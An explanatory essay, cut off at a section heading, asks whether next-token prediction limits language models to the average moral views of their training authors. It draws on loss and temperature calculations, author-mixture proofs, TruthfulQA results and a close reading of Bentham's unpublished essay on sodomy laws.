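# Does Next-Token Prediction Limit Language Models to Average Human Moral Views?

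## What does it mean to say that prediction limits a model's moral views?

Large language models are computer programs that write text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of human writing to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. Many people now bring moral questions to these systems, so it matters what kind of moral judgment such training can produce. One view, called the cap claim here, is that next-token prediction limits a model's moral judgment to the typical level of the people who wrote its training text, because a program trained to match what people write can only return the moral opinions most common among them.

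Suppose a developer trains a model only on English text from the 1840s, including abolitionist tracts, slaveholders' letters, sermons on both sides and newspaper columns by people bored by the subject. Someone types "Slavery is" and lets the model finish the sentence. The training text contains the right answer many times, but it may contain the wrong one more often. The question is whose answer the model will give.

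### From training text to an answer

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the standard account, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, the network reads a stretch of real text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, and takes minus the logarithm of it. The average over all T positions is the loss:

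loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(true next token | all the text before it)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or decent.

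Now put invented figures on the example. After "Slavery is", 45 of every 100 authors write "right", 15 write "tolerable" and 40 write "wrong". A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average loss of 1.01 on that word. A model that backs the largest camp, with 90% on "right" and 5% on each alternative, does worse, at 1.70. One that puts 90% on the compromise word, "tolerable", does worst of all, at 2.56. On this word, then, training favors a model that reproduces the spread of opinion, disagreement included. (The general result needs a proof about mixtures of authors.)

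Probabilities are not yet an answer, because something has to choose a word. The obvious rule is to take the most probable token every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that this makes for generic and repetitive text, so in practice most systems draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. At temperature 1 nothing changes. Low temperatures exaggerate whatever lead the front-runner has:

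| Next word after "Slavery is" | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 45.0% | 52.6% | 76.5% |
| tolerable | 15.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| wrong | 40.0% | 41.6% | 23.5% |

As the sampling temperature approaches zero, "right" gets nearly all the probability, even though it led by only five points among the authors. The network is the same in all three columns.

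### Three meanings of "average"

People who call a model's views "average" can mean several things. They can mean the midpoint of opinion. If the 100 authors are ordered from the strongest defender of slavery to its strongest opponent, the person in the middle writes "tolerable", the least common of the three answers. They can also mean the most common opinion, which is "right". Or they can mean the view of an author drawn at random, which varies from draw to draw, with "right" coming up 45 times in 100 and "wrong" 40 times.

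A base model, which has had only next-token training, comes closest to the random draw. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe such a model as in effect choosing a likely speaker, given the text so far, and then writing as that speaker. To test this, they compared the probability a model gives to human text with the probability it gives to its own output. The two should be about equal if the model matches the spread of human writing. They were roughly equal for base models from the open Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, over five collections of conversations. The versions with further training gave their own output high probability and human text much lower probability. The collections held everyday chat and task-oriented dialogue, not moral argument, so the result supports the general picture but doesn't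 show that base models express moral opinions in the same proportions as human writing.

Lowering the temperature moves the output from a random draw toward the most common answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare this to taking a vote, and they stress that a language model learns to imitate a group of people rather than any one person in it. Neither random sampling nor a low temperature yields the midpoint between views. A base model does not blend abolitionist and slaveholder into a moderate, though it will produce moderate views about as often as moderates appear among the writers of its training text.

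The model predicts words rather than opinions, so the most probable next word can change even when nobody's opinion does. If the 45 defenders had divided between "lawful" (23) and "right" (22), the most probable next word would be "wrong". Authors also have unequal influence, because the loss averages over tokens. A planter who left a thousand letters counts about a thousand times as much as one who left a single letter of the same length.

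### What a model can represent and what it says by default

Few people talk to base models. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. In the second, people usually compare two responses to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind.

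*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user who asks an assistant about slavery hears from much the same character each time, whereas a base model would answer as many different characters.

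An experiment in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the Assistant character derives mainly from people already present in the training text. The researchers used Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose base and post-trained versions are both public. They found a direction in the post-trained networks' internal activity that corresponds to the Assistant, then pushed the base models' activity in that direction. Completions of phrases like "My job is to" shifted toward helpful human types. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that if post-training assembles a character from fragments of many speakers, the character's values may be a patchwork that nobody intended.

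A model can produce answers other than its default one, so a limit on the default need not be a limit on what the model can represent. Conditioning means changing what a model predicts by changing the text that comes before. Suppose 20 of the 40 authors who condemn slavery, and only one of the other 60, open with the words "Fellow abolitionists". After that opening, an accurate model gives "wrong" a probability of 20 in 21, or about 95%, with no change to its weights.

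This reply to the cap claim is correct, but it shows less than it seems to. The same model will defend slavery just as fluently if the prompt starts with a planter's letterhead. The person who typed "Fellow abolitionists" had already chosen the conclusion that slavery is wrong. To seriously challenge the cap claim, a prompt would have to improve the model's moral judgment without indicating which conclusion to reach.

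Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a training goal does not settle what the trained system computes, just as evolution's "goal" of reproduction does not mean that people doing arithmetic are thinking about children. Marks and colleagues make a similar point with a sum: to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs something like the procedure for multiplication. That seems right, and it means that training a model to predict text does not by itself show that the model can only parrot it. But most people who write out a multiplication get it right, so the likely continuation is also the correct one, and better prediction means better arithmetic. In the 1840s collection, the likely continuation of "Slavery is" is the wrong one. A model could need a rich understanding of moral argument to predict all its authors well and still write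 "right" at that point in the sentence.

### Where the cap claim comes from

The claim comes from several arguments that do not all support the same conclusion, and nobody seems to have presented it as a theorem.

The best-known version is in Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper argues that language models manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning, which is what the title phrase refers to. The phrase is now used more broadly. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which disputes the view on experimental grounds, defines its strong version as the claim that word co-occurrence and other surface patterns can ultimately explain everything a model does. The passage in the 2021 paper that is relevant to moral views is a separate one, and its argument would hold even if models understood every word.

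Bender and colleagues argue that social movements work partly through language, by unsettling the dominant account of events and producing new norms and new ways of speaking. A model trained on a fixed collection of text misses later changes of this kind, and technology built on it then risks "value-lock", in which it "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also went back to write up earlier incidents, which changed the record of the past, so a model trained before then would have learned the older record.

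The paper argued that new text would not fully solve the problem. Movements that get little press leave little text, and reporters tend to pass over peaceful protest in favor of dramatic or violent events, so the written record favors those already in power. New ways of framing an issue can also be outweighed by the much larger volume of older writing. Even large companies, the paper said, probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. It said further training on a smaller set of texts might help if someone chose the texts carefully and could check that the model had learned the new framing.

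An earlier part of the paper covers who writes the training text. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up somewhere between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors. The typical author in a training set therefore differs from the typical member of society. The 1840s collection would have this problem in an extreme form, because laws in much of the American South forbade teaching enslaved people to read, so the people with the most at stake left little text.

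This is a warning about lag and skew in the collection of training texts, not about the loss function. The paper proposes selecting texts carefully as the remedy. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) repeats the warning and cites a finding that larger models were no better at predicting text from after their training period, but models updated with newer text were. So the lag looks repairable, at least for prediction. The same paper adds that the lag could get worse if people pick up a model's habits of language, because those habits would then become more common in the text that trains the next model.

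Critics of Delphi, a 2021 system trained on crowdworkers' verdicts about everyday situations, extended the argument about the loss function to morality. Talat, Blix and colleagues point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that a model which minimizes this kind of loss on pairs of situations and judgments can at best give the spread of answers that a poll of the same people would have given at the same time. They add that the average judgment is a poor substitute for ethics, because ethical views develop through debate and through dissent from what people previously accepted. Delphi's developers conceded part of this in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which calls the system "a neural snapshot of its training data".

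The polling argument is sound for Delphi but applies only partly to general language models. Delphi received only a description of a situation, with nothing to indicate what sort of person was judging it. A model trained on whole documents can also use the surrounding text, and its predictions change with the author that the text implies. The argument is therefore strongest when the model is given a question without context.

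The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made the most sweeping version of this claim. In a 2024 interview with New Humanist, she compared AI systems to mirrors that can show only the past, since their data contain nothing else. She argued that new moral paths have to come from human imagination. But people in the past disagreed about morality. In the 1840s, for example, Frederick Douglass was campaigning against slavery. The mirror argument therefore needs a reason why a model must reflect the majority views of the past rather than the best minority views, and it does not include one.

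### The claim at its strongest, and what would test it

A defender of the claim that prediction caps a model's moral views can point to the training loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match what authors write. Training therefore favors sentences for being likely, not for being morally right. Where most authors make the same mistake, the likely sentence contains it, and adding more such authors does not help because they share the error. Post-training brings in human judges, but they belong to a society with its own moral blind spots, serious wrongs that most people of the time do not recognize as wrongs. *ProgressGym*, a project on teaching models how moral views have changed over the centuries, makes this criticism of existing alignment methods. The network may contain all the dissenters' arguments, but nothing in training marks them as better. On this argument, a model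 can rise above the typical view only if a person who already holds the better view selects for it.

Some seemingly relevant evidence has little bearing on whether prediction limits a model's moral views. Today's chatbots condemn slavery, but so does nearly everyone whose writing they were trained on, so this doesn't show that their views differ from the average. A model that writes a fine abolitionist speech on request shows only what it can represent. An assistant that gives wiser advice than most people might do so because of the examples its developers chose, which would be evidence against a limit on assistants but not against a limit on prediction itself.

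A base model would better support the claim if its answers to many disputed questions matched the shares of opinion in its training text, and still matched them when the prompt asked for a wise or thoughtful speaker without naming a conclusion. The strongest evidence against the claim would come from a model trained only on old text. If its answers, either by default or after a neutral request to think carefully, condemned a practice that most writers of that text accepted, the claim would be false as stated. The model would not have to outdo every writer, because the claim is about the typical one. Abreu and colleagues set that higher bar in their definition of "transcendence", which requires a model's average score on a test to beat the score of its best single source.

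The definition also assumes a rule for scoring answers, which is hard to supply for some moral questions. Scoring was simple in the experiments because the researchers had invented the facts and knew which answers were correct. We can judge answers about slavery with hindsight. But no one knows the correct answer about a practice that most people now accept and their descendants may condemn, so researchers who want to measure "better" moral judgment on such questions have to find another standard.

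## Does imitating many authors produce their average?

If someone had found such a standard and could score every answer to a moral question, we could prove how well a predictor can do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transcendence* for any task with a scoring rule. They were thinking of chess rather than ethics, but their first proposition is the closest thing to a theorem for the cap claim.

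### When every author is equally likely

Let k authors write the training text. After a passage x, author i continues with y with probability fᵢ(y | x). Assume that x gives no hint of who wrote it, so each author is equally likely. The continuations that follow x in training then have these probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + ... + fₖ(y | x)]

This is the author mixture, the blend of all the authors' probable continuations, with equal weights in this first case. To see why training leads to it, write q(y | x) for the model's own prediction. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

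−Σ f̄(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(f̄) + KL(f̄ ‖ q)

The first part, the entropy, measures how much the continuations vary, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals f̄, so the best predictor is the mixture itself. (In the "Slavery is" example, the loss of 1.01 was all entropy. Backing the largest camp added roughly 0.7 of divergence.)

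Now bring in the scores. Let R(f) be the expected score of answers drawn at random from f. An expected score is a sum of probabilities times scores, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + ... + R(fₖ)] ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

According to Proposition 1, the model's samples are exactly as good as its authors are on average, so they cannot be better than the best author. A bigger network would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can choose any function.

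The ceiling here is the authors' mean score, which can differ from the "typical level" in the cap claim. If 90 of 100 authors always answer a question wrongly and 10 always answer it correctly, the typical author scores 0 and the model scores 0.1. The model outscores 90 of its authors, but it still answers correctly only one time in ten. If instead 90 authors score 0.8 and 10 score 0, the model scores 0.72, which is lower than the score of 90 of its authors.

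The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Every author is equally likely to have written every passage. Zhang and colleagues remark that a Bayesian weighting of authors might escape the result, and they leave that case to later work.
- The model matches the mixture exactly, and every test passage had some chance of turning up in training.
- The program samples at temperature 1. Lower temperatures change the distribution, and in chess they can lift a model above every player it learned from.
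- The score belongs to one random answer. If a system drafts twenty answers and a good judge picks one, the expected score is no longer the average.
- Nothing but next-token training has shaped the model.

For moral views the first assumption matters most, because real text is full of clues about its author.

### Weighting authors by how well they fit

Let πᵢ be author i's share of the training text, and pᵢ(x) the probability that this author would write the passage x. Bayes' rule gives the probability that author i is the one writing:

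wᵢ(x) = πᵢ pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

The best prediction is then Σ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(y | x). This is the general form of the author mixture, and the argument from entropy and divergence applies to it unchanged. The loss is lowest when the network's outputs match this formula, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. A real network only comes close to matching the formula.

Suppose 90% of authors defend a practice, 10% oppose it, and they all write equal amounts. If someone asks the model about the practice in neutral words that either side might use, the weights stay at 90 and 10, and the model defends the practice nine times in ten. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.81 and 0.01, then rescales them to sum to 1, so the model defends the practice about 99 times in 100.

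Next, someone asks the same question in a style that half the opponents use and only 2% of the defenders. In the 1840s it might have been the plain speech of the Quakers, many of whom opposed slavery. Before the cue, the odds of an opponent were 1 to 9. The style is 25 times as common among opponents, so the odds become 25 to 9, and the chance of an opposing answer rises to 25/34, or about 74%. The same sum with a rarer dissent, held by only one author in a hundred, gives much less:

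| Chance of an opposing answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of authors oppose, no cue | 10% | 1.2% |
| 10% of authors oppose, with the cue | 74% | 89% |
| 1% of authors oppose, no cue | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% of authors oppose, with the cue | 20% | 6% |

An author picked at random from the first group opposes the practice one time in ten. The model, asked without cues at temperature 0.5, opposes it about one time in eighty. So a model's default answer may be worse than a random author's. Low temperatures do help when authors make independent errors, which tend to cancel out. But a moral blind spot is an error that many people share. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them need not help.

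However, the model can still produce the minority view when given a modest cue. Two independent cues of this strength would raise the probability of the one-in-a-hundred dissent to 86%, and a long document supplies many cues. The model's own words also act as cues. If it happens to write "It is a sin", it then gives opponents more weight, and the rest of its answer tends to agree with those words.

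Unlike "Fellow abolitionists", the style does not mention the practice, but a user who picks it because dissenters write that way has still picked the conclusion. The calculation depends on who uses a style, not on whether they are right. In a society whose most educated people defend the practice, educated prose would make a defense more likely. Experiments would be needed to tell whether asking actual models for wisdom works any better.

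### Who writes about what

At any single passage, a weighted average still cannot beat the author who does best on that passage. Across many passages it can beat every individual author, because different authors are best at different things. Take two authors, a and b, and let r stand for an author's expected score on a passage and w for that author's weight there. The model's overall score is the plain mean of the two authors' scores plus half of this quantity:

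E[(r_a − r_b) × (w_a − w_b)]

It is positive when the better author on a passage also tends to be the more likely one. Abreu and colleagues prove that it must be positive for the model to beat both authors. They give the example of lawyers, who are more likely than other people to comment on questions of law.

In law, the people who write most about a subject seem likely to be better judges of it than most. That assumption is much less reliable in morality, because the people who write most about a practice may be those who profit from it. A slaveholding society produces plenty of text about managing slaves, most of it written by the people who manage them. When the people most likely to write about a subject are also its worst judges, the model gives their views more weight and scores below the unweighted average of its authors, even at temperature 1.

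In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) lists the idea that these models are "the average of the internet" as a misconception. Lin argues that bland, consensus answers usually come from product choices: low temperatures, post-training that favors generic phrasing, and the same standing instructions for every user. The calculations above support this, since the same weights gave opposing answers either 1% or 89% of the time, but they don't show that a model will give the better answer. Several of Lin's examples of AI going beyond ordinary human practice involve an explicit test of success. For example, the Go program AlphaGo searched for winning moves and found one that professionals would almost never have played. Lin notes that the method is weaker where the criteria are ambiguous or contested, as they are in most moral disputes.

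### Popular falsehoods as a test

Factual questions have answer keys, so they can test whether prediction favors the popular answer over the right one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and proverbs, that some people get wrong because of a misconception.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The first is a failure to learn, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. A better predictor, such as a larger model, would make this kind of mistake less often. The second is an "imitative falsehood", a false statement that is likely in the training text, which a better predictor should therefore repeat more often.

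For imitative falsehoods the prediction came true. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror." The largest promised seven years of bad luck. The table gives human judges' verdicts on the answers, with size measured in parameters, the network's internal numbers:

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
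| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers both true and informative 87% of the time.

Larger models were less truthful on the benchmark, but much of the decline came from their answering the questions more often. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true, along with statements that are correct but beside the point, and small models gave many such answers. The share of answers both true and informative did not fall between the smallest model and the largest. This doesn't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where such non-answers were not possible.

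The researchers selected 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. But the largest model also scored below the smallest on the other 380 questions, which the researchers wrote without testing them on it. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models that played no part in the selection, showed a similar decline. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The decline also held at temperature 1, so low temperatures were not its only cause.

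Some of the falsehoods were not popular beliefs. Asked what broomsticks can be used for, GPT-3 answered "flying", but when asked about mops, it said people use them to clean floors. Hardly anyone thinks broomsticks fly, but a good deal of writing about broomsticks is about witches. The weights in the author mixture depend on what people write after words like these, which can differ greatly from what people believe. A survey of moral opinion would therefore poorly predict a base model's default answers, even if the model matched its training text perfectly.

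The last two rows of the table show the effect of conditioning on a single set of weights. The "helpful" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who was instructed to research carefully, avoid common myths and say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gave sample answers by a conspiracy theorist. The share of true answers was 12.5% with the harmful prompt and 58.1% with the helpful one. But most of the helpful prompt's advantage over the default prompt came from declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

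### What later models changed

An appendix to the paper reports that in three newer families of models, the decline reversed and the largest models began to improve with size. DeepMind trained one of them, Gopher, on text filtered more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. OpenAI trained InstructGPT further on human preferences. Anthropic trained its model to behave as though a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without this training, Anthropic's model still declined with size. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. Its larger models gave true and informative answers more often than its smaller ones, but plain GPT-3 did not improve with size in this way.

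In *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) found much the same split two years later. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but it improved much more after post-training with human feedback. OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained the benchmark's questions, so some of the gain may come from memorization.

Post-training doesn't always help, either. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the models it tested, and that most of the loss came from the stage in which models learn from example responses. The effect evidently depends on which answers the examples show and the ratings reward. A rater can look up the answer to a TruthfulQA question, but a rater judging an answer about a practice that everyone around them accepts has nothing comparable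 to consult and may reward the shared error.

TruthfulQA is now of little use for measuring current models. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) reports that current models approach the human baseline on this new version.

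In that version too, true answers can often be identified without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues gave a basic statistical classifier only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negative words. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It relied mostly on negation, because the right reply to a myth is often "no" or "nothing happens". The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and in none of the false ones. After the researchers removed 314 of the 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. A high score today may reflect knowledge, a habit of contradicting the question, or earlier exposure to a test that has been public since 2021.

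## Must an accurate predictor understand its most insightful authors?

The theorem about author mixtures limits how good a predictor's answers can be on average, but not how much the predictor must know to get its probabilities right. The main reply to the claim that next-token prediction limits models to average moral views relies on this distinction. To match what people write, a model may have to understand whatever led them to write it, including the reasoning of the most insightful authors.

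### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made this argument in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

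The argument depends on a link between prediction and compression. A program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a shorter file. Patterns of spelling and grammar shorten the file only so far. To shorten it further, the model has to capture what produced the text, which was mostly people. Ilya Sutskever thought a model could work out their thoughts, feelings and ideas from what they wrote. He called text "a projection of the world" in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

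Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, gave examples a few weeks later in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer can pick 53 and 61 and multiply them, but a model given 3,233 has to find the factors, which is harder. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models will not be able to do this for large primes. Another example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists write down what happened, but a predictor that has read only the methods has to work out what would happen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with doctors' case histories.

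Human error is Yudkowsky's most relevant example for moral questions. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who correctly guesses the errors of the person she plays. She can repeat those errors on stage without being as error-prone herself.

Yudkowsky concludes that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people it predicts. That seems right, and it refutes one version of the cap claim, that a model trained on human text can't learn abilities the writers lack. It also fits the finding in Buck, Fabien and Lawrence's *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, so writing and predicting are evidently different skills.

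But a model can predict text better than people without being wiser than they are. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, estimated that GPT-2 already beat humans at predicting almost all text, but not the small part that people care about most, such as answers to math tests and the long-range coherence of stories.

### What a limited network would bother to learn

Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected the next day. He agreed that the task has no ceiling at human intelligence, but pointed out that human brains also try to predict what their senses will report, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe. Trying to predict something doesn't make a person good at it, as with lottery numbers. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore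 weak evidence of what a learner with limited resources will learn.

In Kulveit's view, a network has a fixed capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. Modeling a person in enough detail to foresee their random slips would waste that capacity. Systematic errors are worth predicting, but often the simplest way to predict one is to go through the same process that led the person to make it. A network that does this differs from the actress, who knows better and plays along.

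Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI, asked on the day the post appeared whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. His test is to ask a model for the outcome of a news story, and then to ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people write down, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people there. Christiano expected a model that predicts almost perfectly to have little use for human steps, but thought AI would transform the world well before that point.

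Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the task means much when a model is nowhere near solving it. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. In one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time.

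A later review comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agrees that being human is not enough to solve the training task, but says the post gives too little support for its suggestion that the trained system is a predictor and thinks unlike a human. The reviewer added that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers were also training models on human feedback and synthetic data. It is less academic for moral judgment, because the people giving feedback can make the same errors as the people who wrote the training text.

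Yudkowsky's last line also rejects the view that language models are simulators, which a writer known as Janus proposed in 2022. On that view, a trained network resembles the laws of physics. It carries a text forward step by step and simulates the characters who speak in it. The two descriptions, predictor and simulator, are compatible, because a network that outputs probabilities is a predictor, and a program that repeatedly draws words from those probabilities and feeds them back in runs a simulation.

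### Predicting Bentham's next argument

Sutskever and Yudkowsky drew their examples from science, news and ordinary conversation. An essay by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who was far ahead of his time, can show what their argument implies for moral insight. Around 1785, when England punished sodomy by hanging, Bentham wrote more than 60 manuscript pages against punishing it, but he never published them. The essay first appeared in print as *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham, 1978). Its editor, Louis Crompton, describes it as the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England.

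Suppose a model has to continue Bentham's essay from partway through. The style is easy to pick up but misleading. Bentham calls sex between men an "abomination", a "depraved taste" and a "miserable taste". Most people who wrote that way in the 1780s presumably approved of the law against it, so a model that relied on vocabulary would predict that the essay ends in condemnation. To predict more accurately, the model has to follow the argument.

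Bentham first argues that sex between men does no harm. It causes the partners no pain, since both are willing, gives nobody else anything to fear, and sets no harmful example, since the act itself is harmless. He then goes through the usual reasons for punishing it, including Voltaire's claim that it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham answers that population depends on how much food people can raise, not on how strongly the sexes desire each other. He adds that if concern for population justified burning these men, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire". A model that represented only which side Bentham was on could predict that he would rebut Voltaire, but not which arguments he would use.

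To give the word "monks" a high probability, a model would need to find the general rule behind Voltaire's objection, look for another practice that the rule condemns, and notice that Catholic countries honor that practice. Bentham later uses the same kind of argument when he says that a Protestant who would burn men out of disgust can't consistently condemn the Spaniards for burning Moors or the Portuguese for burning Jews. Researchers could test whether a model learned this kind of argument from the passage on monks by measuring its loss on the later passage with and without the earlier one in context. If it did, the earlier passage should lower the loss by more than shared vocabulary would explain.

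A model that had learned only to argue for Bentham's side would predict other steps in the essay poorly. Bentham takes seriously the objection that men might lose interest in women, because women's interests deserve "just as much attention, and not a whit more" than men's. He then works out that the women who would really lose are those who would otherwise have found husbands. Near the end he concedes that other people's disgust is a real pain and therefore a reason for punishment, and that the pleasure they would take in the punishment counts too. He rejects both reasons because the disgust rests on prejudice, which argument can reduce, and because if dislike justified punishment, "one should never know where to stop". An ordinary advocate would be unlikely to make these concessions. They follow from Bentham's principle that every pain and pleasure counts, so testing whether a model predicts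 them is a good way to check whether it has learned the principle or only the conclusion.

The network also has to do all this quickly. Yudkowsky notes that a model gets a fixed number of computing steps for each token, however long the author took, and Bentham reports "tormenting myself for years" over the question. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were poor at multi-step reasoning unless they could think out loud, and during next-token training a model has to predict Bentham's next word without writing any notes.

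An accurate predictor of Bentham would also have to reproduce his faults. His essay expresses disgust at sex between men and attributes the taste for it to keeping boys together at school and away from girls. His argument that both partners are willing ignores age, although much of his ancient evidence concerns men and boys. By understanding the most insightful author available, a model gains that author's judgment, which may still be far from correct.

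A more basic difference between Bentham's essay and the list of primes is that Bentham's next argument depends on his mind, whereas the factors of 3,233 are the same whatever the writer believes. The results of an experiment don't depend on the writer's beliefs either, so a model that predicts such texts better has to get closer to the facts. If the law Bentham criticizes was unjust, its injustice could affect the text only through people who noticed it. The jurist William Blackstone, whose defense of the law Bentham mocks, did not notice it. To predict both writers, a model has to capture what each believed and how each reasoned, but it doesn't have to determine which of them was right.

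Factual premises are a partial exception. Montesquieu had made a factual claim about bodies, that the practice weakens men, and Bentham answers it with the military record of Greece and Rome. A model that learned ancient history to predict history books would have the evidence that Montesquieu's reason was weak, even while correctly predicting that he would give it. Many moral errors rest partly on false factual beliefs, and Sutskever's argument has force for those errors.

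### How little the loss rewards it

Insightful passages are rare, so predicting them better barely lowers the training loss, which is an average over all tokens. Suppose a collection of 10 billion tokens includes Bentham's essay, which has 50 words like "monks" that are hard to predict without following the argument. A model that follows the argument gives each of these words a probability of one in ten, while a model that has learned only the style gives one in a thousand. Following the argument then reduces the loss on each word by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), or 230 in total, which lowers the average loss by 0.000000023. Learning a punctuation habit that reduces the loss by 0.01 on one token in every hundred lowers the average by 0.0001, more than 4,000 times as much.

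Ward A gave a simpler example of this. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, people care whether the model knows that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, but the loss gives the same weight to predicting the word "rainy". Ward A found this impressive because GPT-4 had come to rival people at what they care about as a by-product of learning everything else.

The figures are worse for Bentham than in the example, because his essay stayed in manuscript. A collection of everything in print in 1800 would not contain it, so it would contribute nothing to the loss. Most people who hold a forbidden opinion have good reasons not to publish it, so the authors whose insight matters most are likely to be missing from such a collection more often than others.

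However, a model can learn Bentham's reasoning from other writers. Lawyers, mathematicians and people who write letters to newspapers also test a rule by applying it to another case. If one token in every 100,000 depends on this kind of reasoning, the collection contains 100,000 such tokens, and learning it reduces total prediction loss by 2,000 times as much as it does on the essay alone. Rarity is then much less of an obstacle. The model would learn the form of argument from common examples, but it may not be able to generalize that form to a subject on which almost everyone in its training text had reached the opposite conclusion.

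### Accurate prediction without the principle

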